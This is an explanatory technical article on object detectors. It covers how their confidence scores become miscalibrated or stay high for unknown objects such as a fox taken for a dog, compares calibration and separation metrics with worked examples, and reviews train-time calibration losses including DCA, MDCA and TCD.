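# Training Object Detectors for Calibrated Confidence and Separation of Unknown Objects, and What to Do When They Cannot Be Retrained

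## How object detectors score boxes, and two ways the scores fail

An object detector is a neural network that finds and classifies the objects in an image. For each object, it outputs a rectangle (the box), a class such as "car" or "person", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Software that acts on the boxes, such as the software in a self-driving car, uses the confidence to decide which boxes to rely on.

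The confidence can fail in two ways. It may not match how often boxes with that confidence are right, which is miscalibration. It may also be high for an object of a class the detector never learned.

### From image to scored boxes

A detector receives a street photograph, 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, that shows two cars, a pedestrian and a fox. It has learned "car", "person" and "dog", among other classes, but not "fox". Its first part, the backbone, turns the pixels into a coarse grid of features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what each patch of the image looks like. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), one step of the grid covers 16 pixels, so this photograph gives about 60 by 40 positions. Each position has nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes roughly 20,000 candidate boxes in total. A small network gives each candidate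 an objectness score, an estimate of the probability that it contains an object of any kind, and shifts the edges of the box for a better fit.

Many candidate boxes lie on the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the best remaining box. About 2,000 boxes are left, and Ren and colleagues passed as few as 300 of them to a second network, which classifies them.

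This second network outputs one raw number, called a logit, for each class and one for "background". The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a region has a logit of 4 for car, 2 for background and 1 for person, and the other classes are negligible. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so car gets 0.84, background 0.11 and person 0.04, and the detector reports a "car" with confidence 0.84. Other detectors apply a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), to each logit z separately. A logit of 4 then becomes 0.98 whatever the other logits are, and the class probabilities need not sum to one.

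*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, by Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, describes a detector's usual last steps: drop the regions classed as background, run NMS, and keep at most the 100 boxes with the highest confidence. This leaves far too many boxes for most uses. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes, a detector called ATSS output 86 boxes per image, while the average image held 7.3 objects. Users therefore set an operating threshold and discard the boxes that score below it. Oksuz and colleagues looked for the threshold with the lowest combined error from missed objects, false boxes and loose fit. It was near 0.30 for ATSS and near 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, so a box scored 0.5 is worth keeping from ATSS but not from Faster R-CNN. At those thresholds, both detectors output about six boxes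 per image.

### Three detector designs

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector because it proposes regions before it classifies them. One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, a one-stage detector that classifies about 100,000 candidates using one sigmoid per class and no background logit. It then discards scores under 0.05 and applies NMS. One-stage detectors in the YOLO family have traditionally added an objectness score.

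DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), has a fixed number of slots called object queries. Each slot outputs one box and a softmax over the classes plus a "no object" option. During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one slot, so the network learns not to output duplicates and doesn't need NMS. Some newer one-stage detectors also work without NMS. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the detector of that name, lists YOLO26 and YOLOv10 (2024) as examples.

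These differences determine where in a detector a repair can be applied. A method that uses the background probability won't work as is on RetinaNet, which doesn't output one, and a method that uses second-stage region features must be applied elsewhere in DETR, which has no second stage.

### When a box counts as right

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

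A predicted box is a true positive if it has the right class, reaches a chosen IoU with a true box (often 0.5), and no better-scored box has already claimed that object. Otherwise it is a false positive. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives. Recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Both depend on the operating threshold, as a test with four true objects and five predicted boxes shows:

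| Confidence of the box | Right? | Precision down to this box | Recall down to this box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The simplest way to compute it is to multiply each gain in recall by the precision at that point and add the products: 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The main AP figure on COCO is also averaged over classes and several IoU thresholds.

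Halving all five confidences changes neither the order of the boxes nor AP, even though a box that had a confidence of 0.90 now has 0.45. AP depends on how well the confidences rank the boxes, not on their values, so a high AP is no evidence that the confidences match how often the boxes are correct.

### Overconfident boxes and unknown animals

When a detector outputs "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.8, there should be a pedestrian 80% of the time (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022, *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*). If only 60% of the boxes with a confidence near 0.9 in a large test set are right, the detector is overconfident, and a driving system that relies on its scores would expect one false box in ten but get four. Oksuz and colleagues found Faster R-CNN strongly overconfident in this sense.

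The detector may label the fox "dog" at 0.9, and then no threshold can remove it without also removing the real dogs scored 0.9. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) trained Faster R-CNN on the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC collection, which include cows and horses but no elephants. The detector labelled an elephant "cow" at 0.96 and "horse" at 0.93.

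A detector can also miss an unknown object by treating it as background. Huseljic and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN and DETR on images with none of the 80 COCO classes, and both assigned the contents to the background with high probability. They give the example of a flock of sheep crossing a road, where a detector trained only on cars and pedestrians would treat the road as empty. Whether a detector labels an unknown object as a known class or as background seems to depend partly on how closely the object resembles a known class. Oksuz and colleagues used detectors' confidences to tell whole images with known classes from images without any. Faster R-CNN separated close-up pictures of house numbers almost perfectly (99.8% AUROC, a measure of ranking on which chance gives 50%), but its AUROC was 83.7% on everyday scenes with unfamiliar objects.

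Domain shift, where known classes appear under changed conditions, is a separate problem from unknown classes. If fog covers the street, the detector should still find the cars, but lower its confidence by as much as its precision falls. The fox is an out-of-distribution (OOD) object, meaning that the detector did not learn to recognise its class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes OOD inputs as different in meaning, so a model should not give them any of its labels. Papers on calibration often call domain shift "out-of-domain", which is easy to mistake for OOD. A good "out-of-domain" result in such a paper is not evidence that a detector can handle unknown objects like the fox.

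Domain shift does not always harm calibration. Huseljic and colleagues tested detectors on photographs from a different collection with the same classes. For giraffes and elephants, which were about 50% larger in the new photographs, calibration errors fell slightly. For ten traffic classes, DETR's AP dropped from 0.49 to 0.38 and its calibration errors rose.

OOD objects are also hard to define, because training photographs contain many things that nobody labelled. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) calls these "known unknowns". For example, a detector could learn to ignore lamp posts if they appear unlabelled in a thousand training images. "Unknown unknowns" are classes that appear in no training image. Unless someone has labelled everything in the training set, it is hard to be sure which kind a given object is. Oksuz and colleagues therefore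 evaluate OOD detection on whole images rather than single boxes.

### Why ordinary training leaves both failures open

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss. For class scores, this is usually the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Under ideal conditions, this loss favours scores that match the true frequencies. If 60% of the candidates that look a certain way hold a car, a score of 0.6 gives the lowest average loss. Detector training departs from these conditions because it changes both the labels and the mix of examples.

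The training labels describe the candidate boxes, not the final boxes. RetinaNet labels an anchor as an object if its IoU with a true box is at least 0.5 and as background if the IoU is under 0.4. Training ignores anchors in between. The network then moves the edges of the box, and precision depends on where they end up, so a score can predict the training label perfectly and still be wrong about the final box.

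The mix is distorted because almost every candidate is background. Ren and colleagues trained their proposal network on samples in which up to half of the anchors were objects. Carion and colleagues instead divided the loss for "no object" by ten. The effect of such a weight is easy to work out for a single yes-or-no score. If a fraction q of similar candidates are objects and the background loss has weight w, the average loss is lowest at

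p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

With q = 0.6 and w = 0.1, this gives 0.94, so even a network that minimised its loss perfectly would assign a confidence of 0.94 to boxes that are right 60% of the time.

RetinaNet's focal loss distorts the scores in the other direction. It multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the correct label, so the loss is a hundred times smaller when p is 0.9. Lin and colleagues also weighted the loss by 0.25 for objects and 0.75 for background. With these settings, a score of about 0.60 minimizes the average loss for candidates that are objects 90% of the time. They made both choices to improve accuracy, not calibration.

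Some experimental evidence supports this account. Huseljic and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of DETR on two animal classes, trying 100 higher background weights, and calibration improved. But the best result came at a weight of 8.6, although, according to the formula, a weight of 1 would remove the bias, so the weighting can hardly be the only cause.

NMS may also contribute to overconfidence, since it keeps only the highest-scoring box in each cluster. In the same study, Faster R-CNN was underconfident about object classes before post-processing and overconfident after it. The comparison is imperfect because the rule for matching boxes to objects also changed. Before NMS, several boxes could count as correct for the same object.

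*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) argues that a network trained on a closed list of classes has to give an unknown object a label from that list, and often does so with high confidence. A softmax divides a total of one among the known classes and background, with no share for an unknown object such as a fox. The split depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 3 for "dog" and 0 for background give the same split, 95% to 5%, as logits of 10 and 7. Weak evidence for "dog" can therefore produce a high confidence if the evidence for everything else is weaker still.

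Separate sigmoids could in principle all stay low for an unknown object, but training lowers them only for the kinds of background in the training data. Dhamija and colleagues point out that no dataset can sample the unlimited number of classes a detector should reject. They also report that YOLO's objectness score, which is meant to indicate a known object, is high for many unknown objects.

The background examples help somewhat. Oksuz and colleagues note that training can include about a thousand times as many non-object regions as object regions, and they credit this imbalance with keeping the detector's classifier from drastic overconfidence on unfamiliar images. On that view, the fox is a problem because it looks like a dog, and an odder object would more likely be classified as background.

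### Changing the weights or working on the outputs

A training-time method changes the detector's weights through its training objective, usually by adding a separately weighted term, called an auxiliary loss, to the ordinary loss. One such term might penalise the gap between confidence and precision, and another might lower the scores of examples that stand in for unknown objects. The developer needs the training data and the computing time for another run, and has to check that AP does not fall.

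A post-hoc method leaves the trained weights unchanged and works on the detector's outputs or internal features. To calibrate Faster R-CNN, Oksuz and colleagues used labelled validation images to fit a straight line for each class that maps the detector's confidence to a corrected one. On new images, this reduced the calibration error, which also counts how well the boxes fit the objects, from 43.3% to 17.7%, while the error they used to measure accuracy stayed at 74.7%. For unknown objects, a post-hoc method computes a new score from the logits or features and rejects boxes on the wrong side of a threshold.

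What a post-hoc method can do depends on which outputs the detector exposes. Correcting confidences requires only the final boxes and some labelled images. Computing a score from logits or features requires access to the network's internals, which a commercial detector may not provide. If the detector has already classed the fox as background and dropped its box, a method that uses only the final boxes cannot recover it.

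## What a calibrated score is, and how it differs from a score that separates unknown objects

A detector's confidence is calibrated if it matches the observed quality of the boxes given that confidence. A score separates unknown objects if it ranks them below objects of known classes. A detector's scores can be perfectly calibrated yet separate unknown objects poorly, or the reverse.

### Measuring calibration error

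The usual measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). Researchers sort the boxes into bins by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width, and compare average confidence with precision in each bin:

D-ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |confⱼ − precⱼ|

Here n is the number of boxes, nⱼ the number in bin j, confⱼ their average confidence and precⱼ their precision. Suppose a detector outputs ten boxes, all labelled "car". Five have a confidence of 0.8, and four of these are correct. The other five have a confidence of 0.4, and two are correct. Precision equals confidence in both bins, so D-ECE is 0.

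The fit of a box affects D-ECE only through the IoU threshold that decides whether the box is correct. Oksuz and colleagues objected that two detectors with the same precision can differ a lot in how well they place their boxes. Their localisation-aware error, LaECE, compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. For one class,

LaECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |confⱼ − precⱼ × IoUⱼ|

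LaECE uses 25 bins for each class and averages the error over the classes, so that common classes don't dominate. If the correct boxes in the example have a mean IoU of 0.75 in each bin, the targets are 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, and LaECE is 0.15.

A box with an IoU of 0.48 still counts as zero in LaECE if the threshold is 0.5. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, lowered the threshold to zero, so that every box matched to an object counts with its actual IoU and only unmatched boxes count as zero. The resulting measure, LaECE0, compares confidence with the mean IoU of all boxes in the bin:

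LaECE0 = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |confⱼ − mean IoUⱼ|

They also defined LaACE0, which has no shared bins and is the average gap between the confidence and IoU of each single box:

LaACE0 = (1/n) × Σᵢ |pᵢ − IoUᵢ|

Both formulas are again for one class, and the reported figure is the average over classes. In the example, suppose each correct box has an IoU of 0.75. The wrong box at 0.8 overlaps an otherwise unmatched car with an IoU of 0.4. Of the three wrong boxes at 0.4, one overlaps another unmatched car with an IoU of 0.3 and the other two overlap nothing. The mean IoU is then 0.68 in the upper bin and 0.36 in the lower one.

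| Measure | What confidence is compared with | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | precision in the bin | 0 |
| LaECE | precision × mean IoU of the correct boxes | 0.15 |
| LaECE0 | mean IoU of all boxes in the bin | 0.08 |
| LaACE0 | IoU of each box | 0.22 |

D-ECE also depends on the number of bins. Suppose two of the five boxes at 0.8 were correct and four of the five at 0.4. With ten bins, D-ECE would be 0.4. With a single bin, average confidence and precision would both be 0.6, so D-ECE would be 0. Kuzucu and colleagues saw the same effect on real data. For Deformable DETR, a variant of DETR, LaECE0 was 12.7% with 25 bins and rose towards the LaACE0 of 27.1% as they added bins.

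Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, dropped the bins. They define the calibration error for a class as the expected gap between a box's confidence S and the average correctness Z of boxes with that confidence:

CE = E[ |E[Z | S] − S| ]

To estimate it, they compare the confidence of each box with a weighted average of the correctness of the other boxes:

CE ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ | Σᵤ k(pᵢ, pᵤ) zᵤ / Σᵤ k(pᵢ, pᵤ) − pᵢ |, where u runs over all boxes except i

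The kernel k gives more weight to boxes of similar confidence and little to the rest. With enough boxes, the estimate converges to the true error, which binned estimates often fail to do, and it is smooth enough to serve as a training loss. However, the kernel width must still be chosen, and the estimate is noisy on small samples. With a very narrow kernel, the ten-box example gives 0.10 instead of 0, because leaving one box out of a group of five changes the precision calculated from the other four.

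### Probability of a correct box, or expected overlap

Researchers disagree about whether a confidence of 0.8 should mean an 80% probability that the box is correct or an expected overlap of 0.8 with a true object.

The definition from Popordanoska and colleagues covers both views because it leaves open how a box's correctness, Z, depends on its overlap. If Z jumps from 0 to 1 at an IoU of 0.5, the definition is the one behind D-ECE. If Z is the IoU itself, confidence should equal expected overlap. They identify this case with LaECE, though it fits the later LaECE0 better, since LaECE gives no credit to boxes below the IoU threshold. Z can also take an intermediate form, such as staying at 0 up to an IoU of 0.5 and then rising linearly to 1.

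The argument for expected overlap is that detection involves both classifying and locating an object. Oksuz and colleagues add that many recent detectors already compute confidence by combining a class score with a predicted IoU. In an example from Kuzucu and colleagues, the box for a detected car has an IoU of 0.48. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the ideal confidence is 0, as if there were no car, whereas a confidence of 0.48 would show that the box is roughly in the right place.

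By contrast, Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, consider it unreasonable to expect calibration for exact positions from detectors that use a step like NMS, as most do. A score that represents expected overlap is also ambiguous. A score of 0.6 could mean that a car is certainly there but its box fits loosely, or that a perfect box surrounds something with a 60% chance of being a car. Software that decides whether to brake needs to distinguish these cases. A probability of correctness is easier to act on, although it is defined only for a chosen IoU threshold.

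A confidence score can't be calibrated under both D-ECE and LaECE unless the correct boxes fit perfectly. Lowering the confidences in the example to 0.60 and 0.30 brings LaECE to 0 and raises D-ECE to 0.15. When Kuzucu and colleagues rescaled Deformable DETR's confidences to reduce D-ECE, it fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, but LaECE rose from 13.2% to 16.3%.

Kuzucu and colleagues advise against averaging D-ECE or any other calibration error over several IoU thresholds, although Conde and colleagues suggest doing so for their own measures, to put more weight on box placement. A single box with an IoU of 0.60 is correct at a threshold of 0.50 and wrong at 0.75, so its average error is ½(1 − p) + ½p = 0.5, whatever its confidence p. The problem is milder for a bin of many boxes. If precision is 0.8 at the loose threshold and 0.5 at the strict one, every average confidence between 0.5 and 0.8 gives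 the same error of 0.15, which still leaves a wide range of confidences with no reason to choose among them.

### Gaps that cancel within a bin

Kuzucu and colleagues also claim that D-ECE favours confidences of 0 and 1. They rewrite the contribution of one bin, apart from the division by n, as

| Σ over correct boxes (pᵢ − 1) + Σ over wrong boxes pᵢ |

and conclude that D-ECE is lowest when every correct box has a confidence of 1 and every wrong box a confidence of 0. Such confidences do bring D-ECE to 0, but they are not the only ones that do, because the absolute value comes after the sum. In the upper bin of the example, the four correct boxes contribute −0.2 each and the wrong one contributes +0.8, which adds up to 0. D-ECE is therefore compatible with extreme confidences without requiring them. The same paper is more careful about LaECE0, for which it describes a match between each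 confidence and its IoU as sufficient but not necessary.

Fitting a correction to targets of 1 for correct boxes and 0 for wrong ones doesn't by itself push confidences toward 0 or 1. Suppose five boxes have a confidence of 0.8 and four of them are correct. If the correction depends only on the original confidence, it must give all five the same new value, and both log loss and squared error are lowest when that value is 0.8.

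The pull that Kuzucu and colleagues describe occurs in measures that average the absolute gap between each box's confidence and its IoU, such as LaACE0. For boxes that share a confidence, this average is lowest when the confidence equals their median IoU, whereas calibration requires it to equal their mean IoU. The five boxes at 0.4 have IoUs of 0.75, 0.75, 0.3, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.36, but a shared confidence of 0.3 gives the lowest LaACE0. If the box with an IoU of 0.3 had overlapped no object, the best shared confidence would be 0, even though two of the five boxes fit well. LaACE0 therefore mixes calibration with the detector's ability to distinguish good boxes from bad ones.

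D-ECE has the opposite weakness. A detector that gave all ten boxes a confidence of 0.6 would have a D-ECE of 0, but its confidences would be useless for deciding which boxes to keep.

### Which boxes enter the calculation

Papers on calibration commonly compute D-ECE on boxes with a confidence above 0.30 and AP on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image. Kuzucu and colleagues object that the two results then describe different sets of boxes, and that a user might keep neither set. The fixed threshold also favours some detectors over others. Of the five detectors they compared, the two-stage RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30 and the best at 0.70.

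They recommend setting the threshold for each detector on validation images, using the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error. This is the combined error that Oksuz and colleagues used to find operating thresholds. With the IoU threshold at zero, it is

LRP = (F + M + Σ(1 − IoU)) / (F + M + C)

where F is the number of false boxes, M the number of missed objects and C the number of correct boxes, over which the sum runs. Unlike AP, this error gets worse if a detector outputs many false boxes with low confidence.

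Such boxes can distort calibration errors as well. Oksuz and colleagues padded a detector's output with one-pixel dummy boxes that had a confidence of 0 and matched nothing. These boxes are perfectly calibrated, so LaECE fell as more were added, while AP stayed the same. Adding ten of them to the ten boxes in the example would lower LaECE from 0.15 to 0.075.

Missed objects don't affect D-ECE or the localisation-aware errors. Conde and colleagues call a detector locally calibrated if the boxes it outputs have the right confidences. Global calibration also covers places where the detector outputs no box. If an object is there, the missing box counts as a confidence of 0. Their quadratic score adds (1 − p)² for each correct box, p² for each false box and 1 for each missed object. The example scores 2.0 if the detector missed nothing and 4.0 if it missed two cars. Conde and colleagues use the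 total because an average would reward a detector for outputting many false boxes at low confidence.

The score of 2.0 for a detector with a D-ECE of 0 shows that the quadratic score also penalises calibrated uncertainty. Conde and colleagues propose a binned alternative that treats missed objects as false boxes with a confidence of 1, which puts them in the top bin. But their formula weights that bin by the number of boxes the detector output there. In the example the top bin is empty, so its weight is zero and missed cars would not affect the result.

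### Many predictions for one object

DETR and its variants don't use NMS to remove duplicates, and their hundreds of slots often produce several boxes for the same object. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, asked which of these boxes have trustworthy confidences. They conclude that training leads the network to give one slot per object a calibrated confidence and to push the confidences of the other slots close to zero, even when their boxes are accurate.

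This happens because of how training pairs slots with true objects. The earlier formula for a down-weighted background loss applies here too, with q now the probability that training pairs a given slot with the object. A slot that is almost sure to be paired gets a confidence close to 1, and a slot that is never paired gets 0. Even the suppressed slots benefit from accurate boxes, because a random box would incur a large loss if training did pair the slot with the object. The confidence is calibrated only when the pairing is close to certain. Otherwise, the reduced weight of the "no object" loss raises the confidence above the probability of being paired.

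A low confidence for "person" is therefore hard to interpret. It may come from the main slot for something ambiguous, such as a person on a billboard, or from a suppressed slot for a pedestrian who is plainly there. Park and colleagues point out that nobody can identify the main slots without the true labels, so users have to rely on a rule such as a confidence threshold, and evaluations should test the detector together with that rule.

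They propose an object-level calibration error (OCE), which is an average over true objects instead of boxes. For each object, they take the boxes that survive the threshold and overlap it sufficiently, average their class probabilities, and compute

Σ over classes c of (y(c) − p̄(c))²

where p̄(c) is the averaged probability and y(c) is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. An object without any such box gets an error of 1. Suppose two boxes on a car give "car" 0.9 and 0.1, and the rest goes to background. The average is 0.5 and the error 0.25. Without the suppressed box the error would be 0.01.

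OCE leads to more sensible thresholds than D-ECE. For Cal-DETR, a DETR variant trained for calibration, AP was best at a threshold of about 0.1, OCE at 0.27, and D-ECE at about 0.9. At 0.9, few boxes are left and many objects are missed, but D-ECE doesn't penalize the misses. OCE, however, leaves out boxes that overlap no true object. A detector could report a car on an empty stretch of road at 0.99 without changing OCE, so OCE can't replace a measure based on precision.

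### Objects that nobody labelled

All these errors are measured against the labels, so a correct box counts as false if nobody labelled its object. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators search four standard collections again for unlabelled objects. The number of labelled objects rose by 40% in COCO's validation images and 8.6% in PASCAL VOC, and in two collections of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes, it rose by 60% and 5.1%.

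The large increases overstate the problem for ordinary evaluation, since the annotators also labelled objects in groups and in regions that the original labels had marked as "don't care". Experts who checked samples of images found that COCO's original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects. Most of the missed objects were small or ambiguous. In a stricter count, Penquitt and colleagues included only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class probability, based on annotators' votes, was at least 0.8. The objects missing from COCO's labels then amounted to 7.3% of the original number.

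Missing labels lower the measured precision and make a detector look more overconfident than it is. If the one "wrong" box at 0.8 in the example surrounds a real car that nobody labelled, the precision of that bin is 1.0 instead of 0.8, and the true D-ECE is 0.10 instead of 0. Calibrating the detector on such labels would make it underconfident. Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed detectors' measured performance considerably but left their ranking mostly intact. A stable ranking does not make calibration measurements reliable, because calibration compares a detector's confidence with its precision, not with its rank.

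### Ranking known objects above unknown ones

The two common measures of separation are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known (in-distribution) object scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5. FPR95 is the share of unknown objects that pass the threshold when it is set to let 95% of known objects through, so lower is better.

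If we add two foxes to the example, and the detector labels both "dog" with a confidence of 0.8, the D-ECE of the ten car boxes is still 0. But of the 20 possible pairs of a car box and a fox, ten are ties at 0.8, and in the other ten the fox has the higher confidence, so AUROC is (10 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.25. Keeping at least 95% of the ten car boxes means keeping all of them, which requires a threshold of 0.4 or less. Both foxes then pass, so FPR95 is 100%. These figures treat all ten car boxes as known objects. With only the six correct boxes, AUROC would be 0.33.

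A detector can also separate unknown objects well and be badly calibrated. If the boxes at 0.8 instead had a confidence of 0.98, those at 0.4 had 0.95, and the foxes had 0.90, AUROC would be 1 and FPR95 would be 0, but D-ECE would be 0.365.

Calibration and separation are independent in this way because calibration papers measure precision on known classes only. If the foxes counted as false boxes, four of seven boxes at 0.8 would be correct and D-ECE would rise to 0.13. D-ECE would then depend on how many foxes the test images contain. A detector calibrated for one mix of known and unknown objects would be miscalibrated for another, whereas AUROC doesn't depend on the mix.

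Oksuz and colleagues' figures show how much calibration and separation can differ in real detectors. They measured LaECE on photographs of known classes from a different collection. They separated whole images by scoring each one with the average of its three highest confidences.

| Detector | LaECE (%) | Image-level AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 43.3 | 94.1 |
| RS R-CNN | 32.0 | 94.8 |
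| ATSS | 15.7 | 94.2 |
| Deformable DETR | 15.9 | 94.7 |

Calibration error (LaECE) varied almost threefold across the four detectors, while AUROC stayed within one percentage point. LaECE would therefore have been a poor predictor of AUROC for these detectors, though four are too few to rule out a correlation. Separating whole images is also easier than separating single boxes when an image contains both a car and a fox.

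### What rescaling can and cannot change

Many post-hoc corrections compute each new confidence from the old one alone. If a correction applies the same strictly increasing function to every box, it can improve or worsen calibration, but it keeps the boxes in the same order, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. Squaring the confidences in the example turns 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.4 into 0.16, which raises D-ECE from 0 to 0.20 but leaves AUROC at 0.25.

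Separate corrections for each class can change the order of the boxes. Suppose the detector is overconfident about dogs, and a correction fitted on real dogs lowers a "dog" confidence of 0.8 to 0.3, while the "car" confidences stay the same. Both foxes now rank below all ten car boxes, and AUROC rises from 0.25 to 1. If the detector were instead underconfident about dogs, the correction might raise 0.8 to 0.9, and AUROC would drop to 0. Either change would be accidental, because the correction was fitted without any foxes.

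Ties have a similar effect. Isotonic regression, a common correction, fits a function that never decreases but may have flat steps, so it can assign the same confidence to boxes that had different ones. If a correction merged 0.4 and 0.8 into 0.6, the ten car boxes would still have a D-ECE of 0. But all twelve boxes would be tied, so AUROC would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, although the new confidences contain no information about which boxes are foxes.

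## Losses that match average confidence to average accuracy

D-ECE is poorly suited to being a training loss because it jumps whenever a box moves from one bin to the next, while training needs a loss that changes smoothly with the network's weights. One family of auxiliary losses avoids this by dropping the bins and comparing average confidence with average accuracy over a mini-batch, the small set of examples that the network processes before each weight update.

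### DCA and MDCA: losses for classifiers

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification*, added the difference between confidence and accuracy (DCA) to the log loss:

DCA = | (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ |

Here N is the number of images in the mini-batch, pᵢ is the confidence in the predicted label, and cᵢ is 1 if that label is correct and 0 otherwise. A weight β, chosen separately for each model, scales the term. The reasoning is that once its accuracy has stopped improving, a network can still lower its log loss by becoming more confident. DCA penalises this because confidence rises while accuracy does not.

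The gradient flows only through the confidences, since cᵢ changes in jumps. If average confidence is above accuracy, DCA pushes down every confidence in the batch with a gradient of the same size, 1/N, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Liang and colleagues note that DCA does not strictly constrain single examples and regard this as a strength.

Across four networks trained on each of four medical datasets, the DCA loss lowered the average calibration error from 10.1% to 3.5% and raised accuracy slightly, from 83.1% to 83.5%. This error is measured like D-ECE, but with accuracy in place of precision. Temperature scaling, a post-hoc method that divides all logits by one number fitted on validation data, lowered the error to 4.3%. Almost all of DCA's gain came from two datasets on which the networks were badly miscalibrated. On one of these, DDSM, temperature scaling did better than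 DCA for three of the four networks.

Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, computed a separate gap for each of the K classes. Their loss, the multi-class difference in confidence and accuracy (MDCA), is

MDCA = (1/K) Σⱼ | (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ[j] − (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ[j] |

where sᵢ[j] is the confidence that image i shows class j, and qᵢ[j] is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. If ten of 100 images show a truck, the average "truck" confidence over all 100 should be 0.10. This also trains the confidences of classes that the network doesn't predict. Despite the name, MDCA uses the frequency of each class instead of accuracy. The frequency doesn't depend on the network, so the non-differentiable part of DCA disappears.

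How much MDCA helped depended on the loss it was added to. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, adding MDCA to the log loss lowered a ResNet-56 classifier's calibration error only from 9.3% to 9.0%, while adding it to focal loss lowered the error from 2.3% to 0.7%. On the ten-class CIFAR-10, however, MDCA cut the error of a smaller network trained with the log loss from 4.3% to 1.7%.

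The log loss itself may explain the small effect on CIFAR-100. Classifiers normally have an adjustable offset for each class in their last layer. The slope of the log loss with respect to the "truck" offset is the average "truck" confidence minus the share of trucks, which is the same gap that MDCA penalizes. Once ordinary training has converged, this slope is close to zero over the whole training set, so MDCA has only the fluctuations between mini-batches left to correct. Focal loss doesn't enforce the same balance, so it leaves more for MDCA to correct.

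Both losses are also limited because they are computed only on training images. If a network has memorised those images, its accuracy and confidence on them are both near 1, so there is no gap to reduce, even if the network is overconfident on new images.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tested domain shift on PACS, a dataset that shows the same seven classes as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. On styles absent from training, focal loss with MDCA gave a class-wise calibration error 26% lower than log loss did, but only 5% lower than label smoothing did, an older technique that trains towards targets slightly below 1.

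### TCD: a classification gap and a localisation gap

Munir, Khan and colleagues (2022) adapted MDCA to detectors in *Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift*, and called their loss TCD (train-time calibration for detection). Their main test used FCOS, a one-stage, anchor-free detector that predicts class scores and a box at every location of the feature grid.

The classification gap is MDCA with grid locations in place of images. For each class, it compares average confidence with the share of locations that carry the class label, over all R locations in all L images of the mini-batch:

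d_cls = (1/K) Σₖ | (1/LR) Σ s[k] − (1/LR) Σ q[k] |

The localisation gap uses only positive locations, which are those that training assigns to a true object. At each one, it compares the confidence ŝ in the predicted class with the IoU of the predicted box, then averages over the Nₗ positive locations of each image and over the images:

d_det = (1/L) Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₙ | IoUₙ − ŝₙ |

TCD is the mean of the two gaps, ½(d_cls + d_det). Munir and colleagues added it to the detector's ordinary loss with no additional weight.

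Suppose an image has 1,000 locations, ten of them on its only car, and "car" is the only class. At five of the ten, the confidence is 0.9 and the IoU is 0.8. At the other five, the confidence is 0.5 and the IoU is 0.6. Confidence and IoU differ by 0.1 at each of the ten, so d_det is 0.1. The "car" confidence averages 0.012 over all 1,000 locations, and the share of car locations is 0.010, so d_cls is 0.002. TCD is the average of d_det and d_cls, or 0.051.

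Nearly all of this comes from the localisation gap, d_det, because the many background locations dilute the classification gap, d_cls. At a car location, the gradient with respect to the confidence has magnitude 1/10 for d_det and 1/1,000 for d_cls. But d_cls is the only part of TCD that acts on background locations, where false boxes can arise.

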